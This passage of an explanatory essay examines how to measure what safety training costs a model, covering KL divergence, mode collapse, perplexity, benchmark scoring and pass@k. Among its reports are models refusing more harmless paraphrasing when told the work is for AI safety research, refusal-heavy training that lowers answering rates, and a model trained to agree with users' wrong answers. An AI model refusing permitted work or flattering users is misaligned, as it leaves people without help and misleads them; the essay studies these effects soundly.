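This is difficult because a token-by-token model has to account for the end of a reply when it chooses the beginning. The same problem arises with much simpler rules. Kim and colleagues consider a rule against the word "malaria", which software can obey by deleting the word from the list of possible next tokens whenever it comes up. But g would also make the model less likely to begin a sentence such as "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of", because that sentence so often ends in malaria. As an invented example, suppose 10% of the base model's texts open with mosquitoes and nine in ten of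 those go on to mention malaria. Under g, only about 1% of texts would open with mosquitoes. If the software just deletes the word, 10% still do, and the model has to finish most of them less naturally.

The theorem rules out an exact match in the worst case but leaves open how close a model can come to g on an ordinary safety rule. Some cases are easy, such as a rule that a reply must start with particular words. Even in hard cases, developers can obtain g without training by sampling from the base model until a permitted reply appears. This takes 1/Z attempts on average, or two for the bleach question. When Kim and colleagues required 30-token texts from Google's Gemma-2B to contain the string "amazing", only 0.23% of the base model's texts qualified, so each success would take about 435 attempts.

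They therefore trained the model to come closer to g first and then discarded outputs that broke the rule. The divergence of g from the resulting distribution was 0.63 nats. They compared this with a crude sampler that added "amazing" as the last token whenever the word had not appeared earlier. Its outputs also satisfied the rule every time, but the divergence was 6.06 nats, so two systems that always satisfy a rule can differ greatly in how much else they change.

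### Why training overshoots

A model close to g would have little excess change. Reinforcement learning often moves models much further, partly because of its objective. With the usual KL penalty, the optimal distribution is proportional to a(y) × exp(r(y)/β). If two replies differ in reward by 0.1 and β is 0.01, reaching that optimum would multiply the odds of the higher-reward reply over the other by exp(10), or about 22,000.

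Suppose a reward model gives the harmful reply about bleach a score of 0, replies B and C a score of 0.9, and the refusal 1.0. The gap between B and the refusal means that raters would choose the refusal about 52% of the time, which is hardly a preference at all. The ideal results of training are:

| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply | 29% | 0.01% | almost 0% |
| Reply B | 42% | 51% | 0.03% |
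| Reply C | 21% | 26% | 0.01% |
| Refusal | 8% | 23% | 99.96% |
| Required change for this share of permitted replies (nats) | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Excess change (nats) | 0.00 | 0.07 | 2.30 |

At β = 0.1, the model almost never gives the harmful reply, and the balance among the others has hardly changed. Reducing β further makes the model barely any safer but turns a trivial preference for refusing into always refusing, so the developer could just choose β = 0.1 here. Choosing β would be harder if the reward model separated harmful from harmless replies by only 0.2, because a penalty weak enough to let training remove the harmful reply would also exaggerate the small differences among the rest.

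GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue from this formula that the objective itself causes narrow outputs. With β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10^43. Better optimisation would not help, since even a perfectly trained model would give nearly all the probability to one kind of answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty counteracts but developers have to tune carefully.

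The argument is weaker when all good replies earn the same reward, as when a program marks each answer right or wrong. Any two correct answers then keep their original odds relative to each other, and the ideal result approaches g as β approaches zero. GX-Chen and colleagues want every good answer to be likely, so they still consider this a failure if the base model strongly favoured one correct answer, because the others remain rare.

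In one experiment, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to produce either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the original model had favoured. But according to the researchers' own formula, the ratio of 1s to 2s should have stayed the same as in the original model. Unless the original model almost never produced one of the numbers, something besides the objective contributed to the collapse.

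Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, look for that cause in how training approaches its target. They think g is the right target for tasks with right or wrong answers, because it contains only correct answers and keeps the base model's variety. They object to the direction in which reinforcement learning measures the distance from that target.

The bleach example shows why the direction of the divergence matters. The usual kind of training tries to reduce KL(p‖g), the divergence of the model from the target. For a model that always answers B, KL(p‖g) is 0.51 nats, so the penalty for dropping C and the refusal is limited. KL(g‖p) is infinite for the same model, because g sometimes gives replies that the model never gives. If a model instead gives the harmful reply 10% of the time and otherwise follows g, KL(p‖g) is infinite and KL(g‖p) is only 0.11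 nats. Training on KL(g‖p) therefore preserves variety but penalizes forbidden replies only lightly, which is a drawback for safety training. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that weaker adherence to constraints could be more concerning when developers use such methods to align models.

One experiment tested a family of measures that runs between the two directions of KL divergence. The starting model was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model already fine-tuned on proofs, and its task was to write mathematical proofs that a program called Lean could check. With a setting near KL(g‖p), the model solved more of the test problems within 256 attempts than after any other method tested. With settings near KL(p‖g), it was right more often on the first attempt, but it could no longer solve some hard problems that the starting model could solve within 256 attempts.

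However, the standard reinforcement-learning runs used no KL penalty, so they did not train the model toward g in either direction of the KL divergence. Adding a strong penalty in the usual direction, with β = 0.1, kept the hard problems mostly solvable, so the direction can't be the whole explanation.

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides separate evidence from mathematics and database queries. After reinforcement learning with the usual penalty or none, the models solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before. Reversing the direction of the penalty, or using a measure that combines both directions, improved results on both single and repeated attempts. But the method also applied the penalty only to problems that the starting model had nearly mastered, so the direction was not the only change.

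Dymetman, who co-wrote the papers led by Khalifa, Kim and Kruszewski, explains how an objective with the right ideal solution can still lead to collapse. With right-or-wrong rewards and no penalty, a model that always repeats one correct answer scores as well as one that gives every correct answer. A small penalty makes g the best distribution. But if the model cannot represent g, training produces a different distribution, and when β is small, even a slight advantage in correctness outweighs a large loss of variety. A token-by-token model can easily repeat one correct answer, and doing so gets nearly the maximum reward.

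Dymetman demonstrates this on a model small enough to calculate exactly. The model writes sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if it starts and ends with the same token. The model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it chooses the third without access to the first. The filtered distribution spreads its probability over the nine correct sequences. At β = 0.2, the model instead gave 97% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1, it gave 97% to 000 alone.

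The same small model could have come much closer to g, but when Dymetman trained it to minimise KL(g‖p), only about 39% of its sequences were correct, compared with 35% for the base model. If "correct" meant "safe", few developers would accept such a low rate in exchange for staying closer to g. Dymetman also tried a version of the model that could represent g exactly. It still collapsed when training began with a very small β, though starting from a model trained with a larger β greatly reduced the problem. The result can therefore depend on how training proceeds, as well as on the target and the limits of the model.

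In safety training, which explanation matters more probably depends on the form of the reward. A reward model trained on human preferences gives different scores to replies that are all acceptable, so a model that fully optimizes the objective will concentrate on the highest-scoring ones, as GX-Chen and colleagues argue. A classifier that only marks replies as safe or unsafe gives all safe replies the same score, so any collapse must come from the training process or from what the model can represent. None of these experiments tested refusal training, and supervised fine-tuning may narrow a model's outputs before reinforcement learning begins.

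### Probability moved and value lost

KL divergence measures how much probability moved between replies, regardless of how useful those replies were. Suppose that reply C in the bleach example only paraphrased reply B. About 0.41 of the 0.51 nats of excess divergence in the model that always answers B would then come from dropping the other wording, which no user would miss. An evaluator could avoid counting this change by grouping replies with the same meaning before calculating the divergence, but would first have to decide which differences in meaning matter.

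A serious loss can also produce a small divergence. If 1% of a base model's replies about a medicine mention a rare but fatal interaction, and training removes those replies without changing the relative probabilities of the rest, the divergence from the base model is about 0.01 nats. The measure also doesn't distinguish restraint from loss, because a model that refuses every question about fireworks has the same divergence whether or not it still knows the chemistry.

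Excess change may increase variety. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward for good replies that the base model seldom gives, so that ideal training would make all good replies equally likely. For the permitted replies about bleach, this would give B, C and the refusal a probability of one third each. The entropy would be 1.10 nats, compared with 0.90 under g, and the model would have 0.24 nats of excess change.

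Measuring value requires deciding what each reply is worth and to whom. If B and C are each worth 1 to a user and a refusal is worth 0, g averages 0.9, and the model that always answers B scores 1.0 despite its excess. But a user who has already breathed in the gas needs the first aid in C, which g gives 30% of the time and the model that always answers B never gives.

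## Perplexity as a measure of damage

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a fixed text, such as a set of Wikipedia articles. It is easier to measure than excess change because it requires only the model and the text. To calculate excess change, an evaluator has to sample replies and decide which ones the rule permits. But if a safety-trained model predicts the text worse than its base model did, the difference is not necessarily damage.

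### How perplexity works

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The average loss over all the tokens in a text is the log loss, also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the log loss. If a model gives every actual next token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, the same as if it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens.

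Let s be the distribution that the text comes from. The expected log loss of a model p on that text is

−Σ s(y) log p(y) = −Σ s(y) log s(y) + Σ s(y) log( s(y) / p(y) )

= H(s) + KL(s‖p)

The first term is the entropy of the source, which no model can reduce. The second is the KL divergence of the source from the model. If training increases that divergence, the loss rises by the same amount, regardless of how much knowledge the model retains.

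Suppose the test text continues the prompt "The nurse said that" with "she" nine times as often as with "he". A base model that matches these proportions has a loss of 0.33 nats on the pronoun and a perplexity of 1.38. A model trained to balance the pronouns has a loss of 0.69 nats and a perplexity of 2. This 45% increase in perplexity results from the behavior its developers wanted.

Even a change in temperature, which leaves the weights identical, raises perplexity. On cat names drawn from the base model at T = 1, the base model's perplexity is 3.36 at T = 1 and 3.89 at T = 0.5.

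Averaging over tokens also hides where a change happened. Suppose training makes 1% of the tokens in a text a hundred times less likely and leaves the rest unchanged. The average loss rises by 0.01 × log 100, or 0.046 nats, and perplexity rises by 4.7%. Making every token 4.5% less likely would produce the same rise. The first pattern might come from a model that has learned to avoid insults, and the second from one that has become slightly worse at everything. An evaluator can tell these patterns apart by looking at the loss on each token, but not from perplexity alone.

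Perplexity penalizes safety training especially heavily if the test text contains forbidden replies. Suppose the text consists of the base model's own replies to the question about bleach and ammonia, half of them harmful. Reducing the harmful share to 1% requires a change of 0.64 nats, measured by KL(p‖a). The increase in loss on the base model's replies measures divergence in the other direction, KL(a‖p), and is at least 1.61 nats per reply. Cutting the harmful share to 0.1% raises that minimum to 2.76 nats, and each further tenfold cut adds about 1.15 more. As the harmful share approaches zero, the loss grows without limit, while the required change never exceeds 0.69 nats. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could have any level of ability.

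### Why researchers use it

Predicting text well often requires more than knowing how language is used. For example, to predict the last line of a worked calculation, a model has to get the answer right. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most other techniques harness the intelligence this produces.

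The link between loss and ability is closest when the pretraining data stay the same. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) use the term "perplexity-capability correspondence" for the finding that models trained on the same data to the same perplexity have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, architecture, training settings or tokenizer. They take this result from a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues and assume it in their own experiments. Predicting task scores directly from a model's size and amount of data works less well. In one analysis they cite, as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

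Perplexity can also reveal that a model is broken. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied methods that change a single fact in a trained model by adjusting its weights. When they used one method to teach the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, the model began to write nonsense, and its scores on three standard tests fell almost to the level of guessing. Running benchmarks after every edit would take too long, so they looked for a faster way to detect the damage.

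They edited three models, one or more times each, to produce versions at 23 levels of perplexity, from near the original model's to around 50,000. Higher perplexity on ordinary English sentences from books, Wikipedia and the web generally went with lower scores on up to six tests of knowledge, reading and common sense. Perplexity also indicated damage better than a standard check for side effects, which tests whether an edit has changed the model's answers about unrelated facts. One edit to the smaller GPT-2 XL passed that check perfectly, but the model's perplexity was 6,275 and it scored 55% on a test of physical common sense where guessing gets 50%. Another edit failed the check, but the model had a perplexity of 68 and scored 71% on the same test.

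Rises of that size are hard to explain as targeted changes. Raising perplexity from 10 to 10,000 adds 6.9 nats to the average loss. If the change affected only 1% of tokens, each of them would have to become about 10^300 times less likely. Unless training banned some token outright, as in Ivanov's example, the model must have become much worse at predicting ordinary text. Yang and colleagues recommend perplexity only for detecting drastic changes of this kind, not for precisely comparing the abilities of different models.

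### Loss before post-training

Perplexity returned to prominence in November 2026, when Pachocki published OpenAI's measurements and proposed that developers use it to set shared safety standards. The measurements cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same internal OpenAI code, which the company had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which means that perplexity fell by about 2% a year and then by about 14%.

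These figures show how much a small difference in loss can matter in pretraining. In the earlier example, a hundredfold drop in the probability of 1% of tokens added 0.046 nats, which is about as much as the loss of OpenAI's base models fell in two years at the slower rate. The texts are different, so the comparison is only rough. A base model with a loss 0.046 nats higher because of weaker pretraining would probably be less capable in many ways, while a model that had learned to avoid a few words might be just as capable as before.

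OpenAI's data and METR's analysis both concern base models, so they do not show how post-training affects perplexity or whether post-training causes damage. Anthropic's reply to the proposal, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers pretraining loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

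Models with similar base-model loss can have very different abilities if their post-training differs. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) makes a similar point about GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, whose base models scored about the same despite nearly three years of progress between the finished models. It also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, which would distort comparisons across that change. A model and its safety-trained version normally use the same tokens, so this problem seldom affects measurements of damage.

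Ivanov looked for the same pattern in 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. A formula based on the base model's log-perplexity and the finished model's release date accurately predicted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability (R² = 0.90). Among models whose base models had the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best public models improved overall. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on web pages, code or other text. Release date stands in for everything that improved over time, so the estimate does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, let alone safety training.

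Perplexity tracks capability only when the training data stays the same. Post-training changes both the data and the objective, so the relationship does not hold when comparing a model before and after safety training.

Greater confidence is one reason perplexity can misrepresent a model's ability. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that choosing the model with lower perplexity does not always select the more accurate one. A more confident model has lower perplexity only if its accuracy has risen enough to match. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. The first always gives its preferred answer a probability of 60% and is right 60% of the time, so its perplexity is 1.96. The second gives its preferred answer 99% and is right 70% of the time. It answers more questions correctly, but its perplexity is 4.01 because each confident mistake raises perplexity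 so much. Post-training that made a model both more accurate and overconfident could also raise its perplexity.

### Predicting text and acting as an assistant

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) directly tested how RLHF affects perplexity. The study compared the base model Llama 2 with two post-trained versions, Llama 2 Chat and Tülu 2, and the base model OLMo with its RLHF version. These comparisons cover all of each model's post-training, so they don't isolate the effect of safety training. The models also predate the long reinforcement-learning runs of recent reasoning models, so the results are mainly evidence about an earlier generation.

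The team tested the models on nine collections of text in four groups. The first group represented typical pretraining data and contained Wikipedia, the web collection C4 and scientific papers. The second contained BBC news stories and newer scientific papers, all published after the models' release. The third contained instructions with replies, and the fourth contained three sets of conversations with chat assistants. The post-trained models consistently had higher perplexity than their base models, even on the conversations.

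The result for conversations has the same limitation as the one for Wikipedia, although it looks more damaging because post-training prepares a model for chat. A collection of chats is also a text source with its own wording and its own mix of good and bad replies, and RLHF's objective does not include matching those proportions. A model that has settled on one way of answering will give a low probability to many other acceptable answers.

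Li and colleagues also checked whether the post-trained models had merely become overconfident. They used the Shannon game on Lambada, a test of predicting a passage's last word. In the Shannon game, a model ranks the possible next tokens, and its score is the number of wrong tokens it ranks above the right one. Temperature doesn't affect this score, because it changes the tokens' probabilities but not their order.

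| Llama 2 version | Right word ranked first | Average wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, base | 68.4% | 7.62 |
| 7B, RLHF | 56.7% | 9.99 |
| 70B, base | 67.6% | 6.18 |
| 70B, RLHF | 66.5% | 8.64 |

The post-trained models were worse at ranking words, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. However, the size of the loss depends heavily on the measure. The larger model ranked the right word first almost as often as before, but its average number of wrong guesses rose by 40%. A few words pushed far down the list could account for most of that increase. Askell and colleagues also found that Lambada scores are sensitive to formatting.

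Li and colleagues then trained both the base models and the post-trained models further on the training portion of each collection and measured perplexity again. The post-trained models still had higher perplexity than the base models, including on conversations. This is better evidence of a lasting change than the first comparison, because both models were now learning to match the same text, and training no longer favored refusals or a preferred style.

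But the retraining does not prove that the post-trained models had permanently lost anything. These models were worse at predicting the text to begin with, so the same amount of retraining might not take them as far, and a longer run might close the gap. Li and colleagues also could not repeat the experiments with different random seeds because of the cost, which would have shown how much the results vary by chance. They conclude only that the ability to predict text is not trivial to recover.

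### The planning explanation

Li and colleagues argue that the change helps models write long answers. A base model samples from all the documents that could follow a prompt, and one odd token can change the direction of the text. An assistant has to complete its answer, which is easier if it can predict what it will write later. In their view, post-trained models achieve this by steering towards familiar passages ("anchor spans").

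To find these spans, the team sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts and aligned them using software for comparing genetic sequences. They gave the base models a more restrictive sampling setting so that both kinds of model used a similar variety of short phrases. Even so, the RLHF models repeated long passages far more often. On average, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in 60% of the RLHF answers to a prompt, and about a quarter of the answers shared a phrase of 25 tokens. When asked to compare Python and JavaScript, Llama 2's RLHF version repeated several passages in the same order in nearly all its answers, with different text in between.

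The models' confidence also depended on who wrote the text. On its own output, an RLHF model gave its most likely next token a probability of nearly 90% on average, compared with well below 70% for a base model. On human text, the RLHF models spread probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did. Post-training had therefore narrowed the models' own output without making their predictions equally confident on all text.

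It is less clear whether this amounts to planning, since the repeated passages could simply be mode collapse onto phrases that raters liked. Li and colleagues have some evidence that the models' activations contain information about later tokens. By training a simple classifier on those activations, they could predict an RLHF model's next few tokens more accurately than a base model's. But they acknowledge that this is partly because RLHF models write more predictable text.

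Li and colleagues also argue that any model of fixed size must trade prediction against action. Their experiments do not test this. The trade-off would not necessarily be a problem for developers, who could keep the base model and use it when they need predictions. Li and colleagues suggest combining the two in one system. The loss matters most to people who have only the finished model and want it to behave like a sample of human writing, for instance to predict human choices.

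### Perplexity as a fluency score

Some evaluations reverse the roles. They take text written by the model under test and measure its perplexity under a second model, the judge, treating a low figure as a sign of fluent writing. If q is the judge's distribution, the expected loss is

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

Here the entropy belongs to the model under test. A model can therefore improve its score by writing less varied text, which would usually hurt it in a test on human text. The cat names show how far the two measures can disagree when the base model is both the source of the text and the judge:

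| | Base model, T = 1 | Base model, T = 0.5 | Ideal training, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on names from the base model | 3.36 | 3.89 | 20.6 |
| Perplexity of its own names under the judge | 3.36 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

The trained model almost always outputs the name Smokey. Its perplexity on the base model's names is above 4, which is the perplexity of guessing at random among the four names, yet the judge gives it the best score.

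Repetition also lowers perplexity, because a sentence is easier for the judge to predict after it has appeared once in the text. Suppose the judge's loss on a sentence is 3 nats per token the first time and 0.1 nats per token each time after that. Writing the sentence once gives a perplexity of 20, and writing it ten times in a row gives 1.5. Text with a low perplexity can therefore be clear, dull or stuck in a loop.

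Li and colleagues found a similar reversal when they measured each model's perplexity on its own text. The RLHF models had lower perplexity than the base models, although they were worse at predicting human text. A reported change in perplexity after training means little unless readers know who wrote the text and which model assigned the probabilities.

### Interpreting a rise on human text

To use perplexity as evidence of damage from safety training, an evaluator should compare the model just before and just after the training, on text that the training was not supposed to affect. Arithmetic textbooks are better for this than internet forums, because a less abusive model should predict some forum text worse. The evaluator can then set each model's temperature to the value that predicts the text best, which removes any difference due only to uniform sharpening or flattening of the model's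 predictions. If perplexity is still higher for the model after training, and the increase is spread over most of the tokens, the model has probably become worse at predicting that kind of text. The evaluator would still need to test the model's answers to find out whether it has also become worse at arithmetic.

An almost unchanged perplexity doesn't rule out a serious loss, for the same reason that a small KL divergence doesn't. If the name of a fatal drug interaction accounted for one token in 100,000 of a medical text and training made that name a thousand times less likely, perplexity would rise by only 0.007%.

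## Benchmark scores and repeated attempts

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Unlike perplexity, it tests the answers a model gives. Most reported alignment taxes are differences between benchmark scores, which depend on several things besides ability.

### What a score combines

To earn a mark, a model must attempt the question, know enough to answer it, avoid slips on that attempt and write the answer in a form the grader accepts. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and safety training then makes it decline 4% of questions at random. Its score falls to 0.96 × 80% = 76.8%. If training also makes it put its answers inside long explanations, so that the grading software misses one in twenty correct answers, the score falls to 73.0%. That is a drop of 7 points, although the model knows as much as before.

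An evaluator can find the cause of a lower benchmark score by counting refusals, unreadable answers and wrong answers separately. A model may give a wrong answer to a question it can usually answer correctly or to one it can't answer, so the evaluator has to ask each question several times to distinguish the two cases.

### Refusals counted as errors

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) described it as the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, with additional guardrails. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screened each prompt for topics such as biology and cybersecurity. When a classifier flagged a prompt, evaluators using Anthropic's programming interface got a refusal. They could then send the prompt to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, or mark the question as failed.

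*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The testing company Vals AI scored the model at 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, and at 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, which lowered its rank from 2nd to 94th. The 38-point gap doesn't show that Fable 5 knows less science, because the flagged questions never reached it. The classifiers that flagged them are separate from the model, so the gap results from filtering, not safety training.

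These refusals were systematic. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and expected to block many legitimate ones. An average can hide this pattern. For example, counting refusals as failures lowered Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

Leaving the refused questions out doesn't solve the problem either. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports on the next version, tested with two other Claude models standing in when a filter stepped in. On SRE Bench, a test of keeping computer systems running, the stand-ins helped with 195 of 262 tasks. The published percentages imply three possible scores:

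| Treatment of the 195 tasks | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them if solved | 60 of 262 | 22.9% |
| Count them as failures | 28 of 262 | 10.7% |
| Leave them out | 28 of 67 | 41.8% |

The 22.9% score includes other models' work, and the 10.7% score counts the filter's decisions as the model's mistakes. The 41.8% score covers only the quarter of the tasks that the filter let through, and those may have been easier than the rest. Running the same test on Claude Mythos 5.1 would allow a cleaner comparison, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it and the tested model as one model with different levels of safeguards.

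Models can also refuse harmless requests because of their training. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* reports a 2025 test of four Claude and Gemini models on 100 harmless paraphrasing tasks, in which some of the models refused more often when the prompt said the work was for AI safety research. Those words don't make paraphrasing harder, so the extra refusals are collateral restraint. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the models very rarely refused harmless prompts about ordinary policy topics. The filters may therefore account for much more of a recent model's lost score than its own refusals do.

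### Measured alignment taxes

The InstructGPT team reported the first well-known regressions in 2022, and later studies often found small ones. Young cites a 2026 method that lowered scores by less than 1% on most benchmarks but by up to 2.67% on mathematics and coding, and a 2025 study in which reasoning declined more than other abilities.

Sun and colleagues started from models that already followed instructions and trained them on 10,000 risky prompts, with refusals written by GPT-4o mini as the model answers. They also tested a way to reduce the side effects. At each step, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights. Sun and colleagues computed further gradients from 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones, and removed from the safety gradient g any part that pointed along them:

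g′ = g − U(Uᵀg)

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the helpful and truthful gradients. To a first approximation, a small step along g′ leaves the model's loss on those examples unchanged. The approximation holds only near the current weights, so they recomputed U every 30 steps during supervised fine-tuning. The scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were:

| Test | Before | After refusal training | With projection |
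|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies under attack (StrongReject) | 44.8 | 90.5 | 87.4 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.3 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 34.2 | 34.2 | 34.7 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| Language tasks with misleading wording (AdvGLUE) | 77.6 | 69.5 | 69.7 |

On SimpleQA, the model lost three-quarters of its few correct answers, yet its scores on the two multiple-choice tests of knowledge hardly changed. This suggests that the drop came more from a reduced tendency to answer than from lost knowledge. The model still scored 3.4 on SimpleQA when Sun and colleagues replaced the reference examples with 200 school mathematics problems, which supports this interpretation. Those problems contain few of the facts that SimpleQA tests, but they may preserve a general tendency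 to answer. Only a count of refusals and wrong answers could confirm this.

Sun and colleagues report an average gain of 33.9% for plain refusal training and 39.1% with the projection. These figures match the mean of the percentage changes on ten tests of safety and ability. SimpleQA started so low that its recovery alone adds 8.5 points to the average, more than the 5.2-point difference between the two methods. The researchers advise reading the separate scores. They also used only the unsafe half of XSTest, a test that includes harmless questions resembling harmful ones, so their results don't show how often the trained models refused harmless requests.

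Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed the pretraining data instead, training 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without invented documents about AI systems behaving well. These documents made up about 1% of the text and cut the base model's rate of choosing the misaligned option in test scenarios from 45% to 9%. All the models then went through identical post-training, so the comparison isolates the documents' effect. The average over seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when the documents appeared throughout pretraining, and to 47% when they appeared only near the end.

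Different versions lost points on different tests. Adding the documents throughout training cut the score on easy science questions from 85% to 74%, but adding them late cut it only to 83%. On MMLU, the late versions scored 47%, compared with 51% for the early version and 53% without the documents. This pattern might be due to chance variation between training runs. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the runs with different random seeds, so it is unknown how much two models trained on the same data would differ.

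In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained models on a new task and compared seven ways of preserving good behaviour elsewhere. In every setting, methods that preserved more good behaviour tended to lose some performance on the task. But in one of the two main settings, the task was to give harmful medical advice. Performance there meant how often the model gave such advice, so a drop is a change in propensity rather than a loss of ability.

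In the other setting, which did involve ability, Azarbal and colleagues taught Gemma 2B to find greatest common divisors, using examples in which any answer the user proposed was correct. The model got better at arithmetic but also learned to agree with wrong answers. They counted this as sycophancy only if the model gave the right answer when asked plainly, so that mistakes due to ignorance were excluded. Giving extra weight to examples of good behaviour prevented the problem only when it also weakened the model's mathematics. A KL penalty on those examples and a form of gradient projection did better, though the results varied widely over six training runs.

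### The argument for a negative tax

*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argues that alignment can make a model more capable. Its main example is RLHF, which every leading laboratory adopted because it made models more useful, and it notes that GPT-4 is far more useful than its base model. It also cites a 2022 Anthropic finding that alignment training improved large models but made those with fewer than about 10 billion parameters less capable. All the models in the experiments described above are below that size, so the losses may not occur in the much larger models that most people use.

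In Young's geometry, moving towards safety can raise or lower a capability, depending on the angle between the safety direction and the capability's direction. Moving one unit towards safety changes the capability by the cosine of that angle, so the capability gains half a unit at 60 degrees and loses half a unit at 120 degrees. Young's tax rate for a single capability is the square of the cosine, which is 0.25 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether safety helps or harms the capability.

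The RLHF example doesn't show that the model kept its abilities, because a model can become more useful while losing some ability. Suppose a base model answers 20% of questions correctly with a plain prompt and 70% when the prompt includes worked examples. After post-training, it answers 65% correctly with a plain prompt and no more than that with examples. Users who write plain prompts see a gain of 45 points, but the model's best score has fallen by 5.

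RLHF also rewards helpfulness and harmlessness together. One commenter on the article expected that telling raters to ignore harmlessness would make a model more capable. If so, the gains come from the helpfulness training, and the safety training still reduces capability. Testing this would require two models whose post-training differed only in the safety examples, and GPT-4 and its base model differ in far more than that.

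### Success in repeated attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is the usual benchmark score. Suppose model A solves each problem with probability 0.3 on each attempt, while model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest.

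| Attempts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% |
| 2 | 51% | 50% |
| 4 | 76% | 50% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 50% |

A is already slightly ahead after two attempts, because it can solve problems that B can't.

In practice, evaluators draw n samples for each problem, count the c correct ones and calculate the chance that a random k of the n include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

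Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct answers among 32 samples, pass@8 is 44%.

Repeated attempts can show that some refusals don't reflect a missing ability. Suppose a model declines 4% of the time and is right 80% of the time when it answers. If it declines at random on each attempt, its pass@4 is 99.7%, and the refusals have almost no effect. If it always declines the same 4% of questions, its pass@4 is 95.8%, and more attempts can never raise the score above 96%. The score therefore can't distinguish a consistent refusal from a missing ability, however many samples the evaluator draws.

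Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning on checkable answers gives models new abilities. Their mathematics experiments started from base models, so they isolate the effect of this kind of training, which includes no safety training. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but on every mathematics benchmark the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the base version of a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than the trained version.

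Training increased both the number of problems the models solved on almost every attempt and the number they never solved. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

A base model might reach right answers by luck if it guesses often enough. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics questions that each model could solve. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's 25 questions and for 23 of the trained model's 25. The same crossover appeared in programming, where passing every test by guessing is nearly impossible. However, the starting models in those comparisons had already been post-trained.

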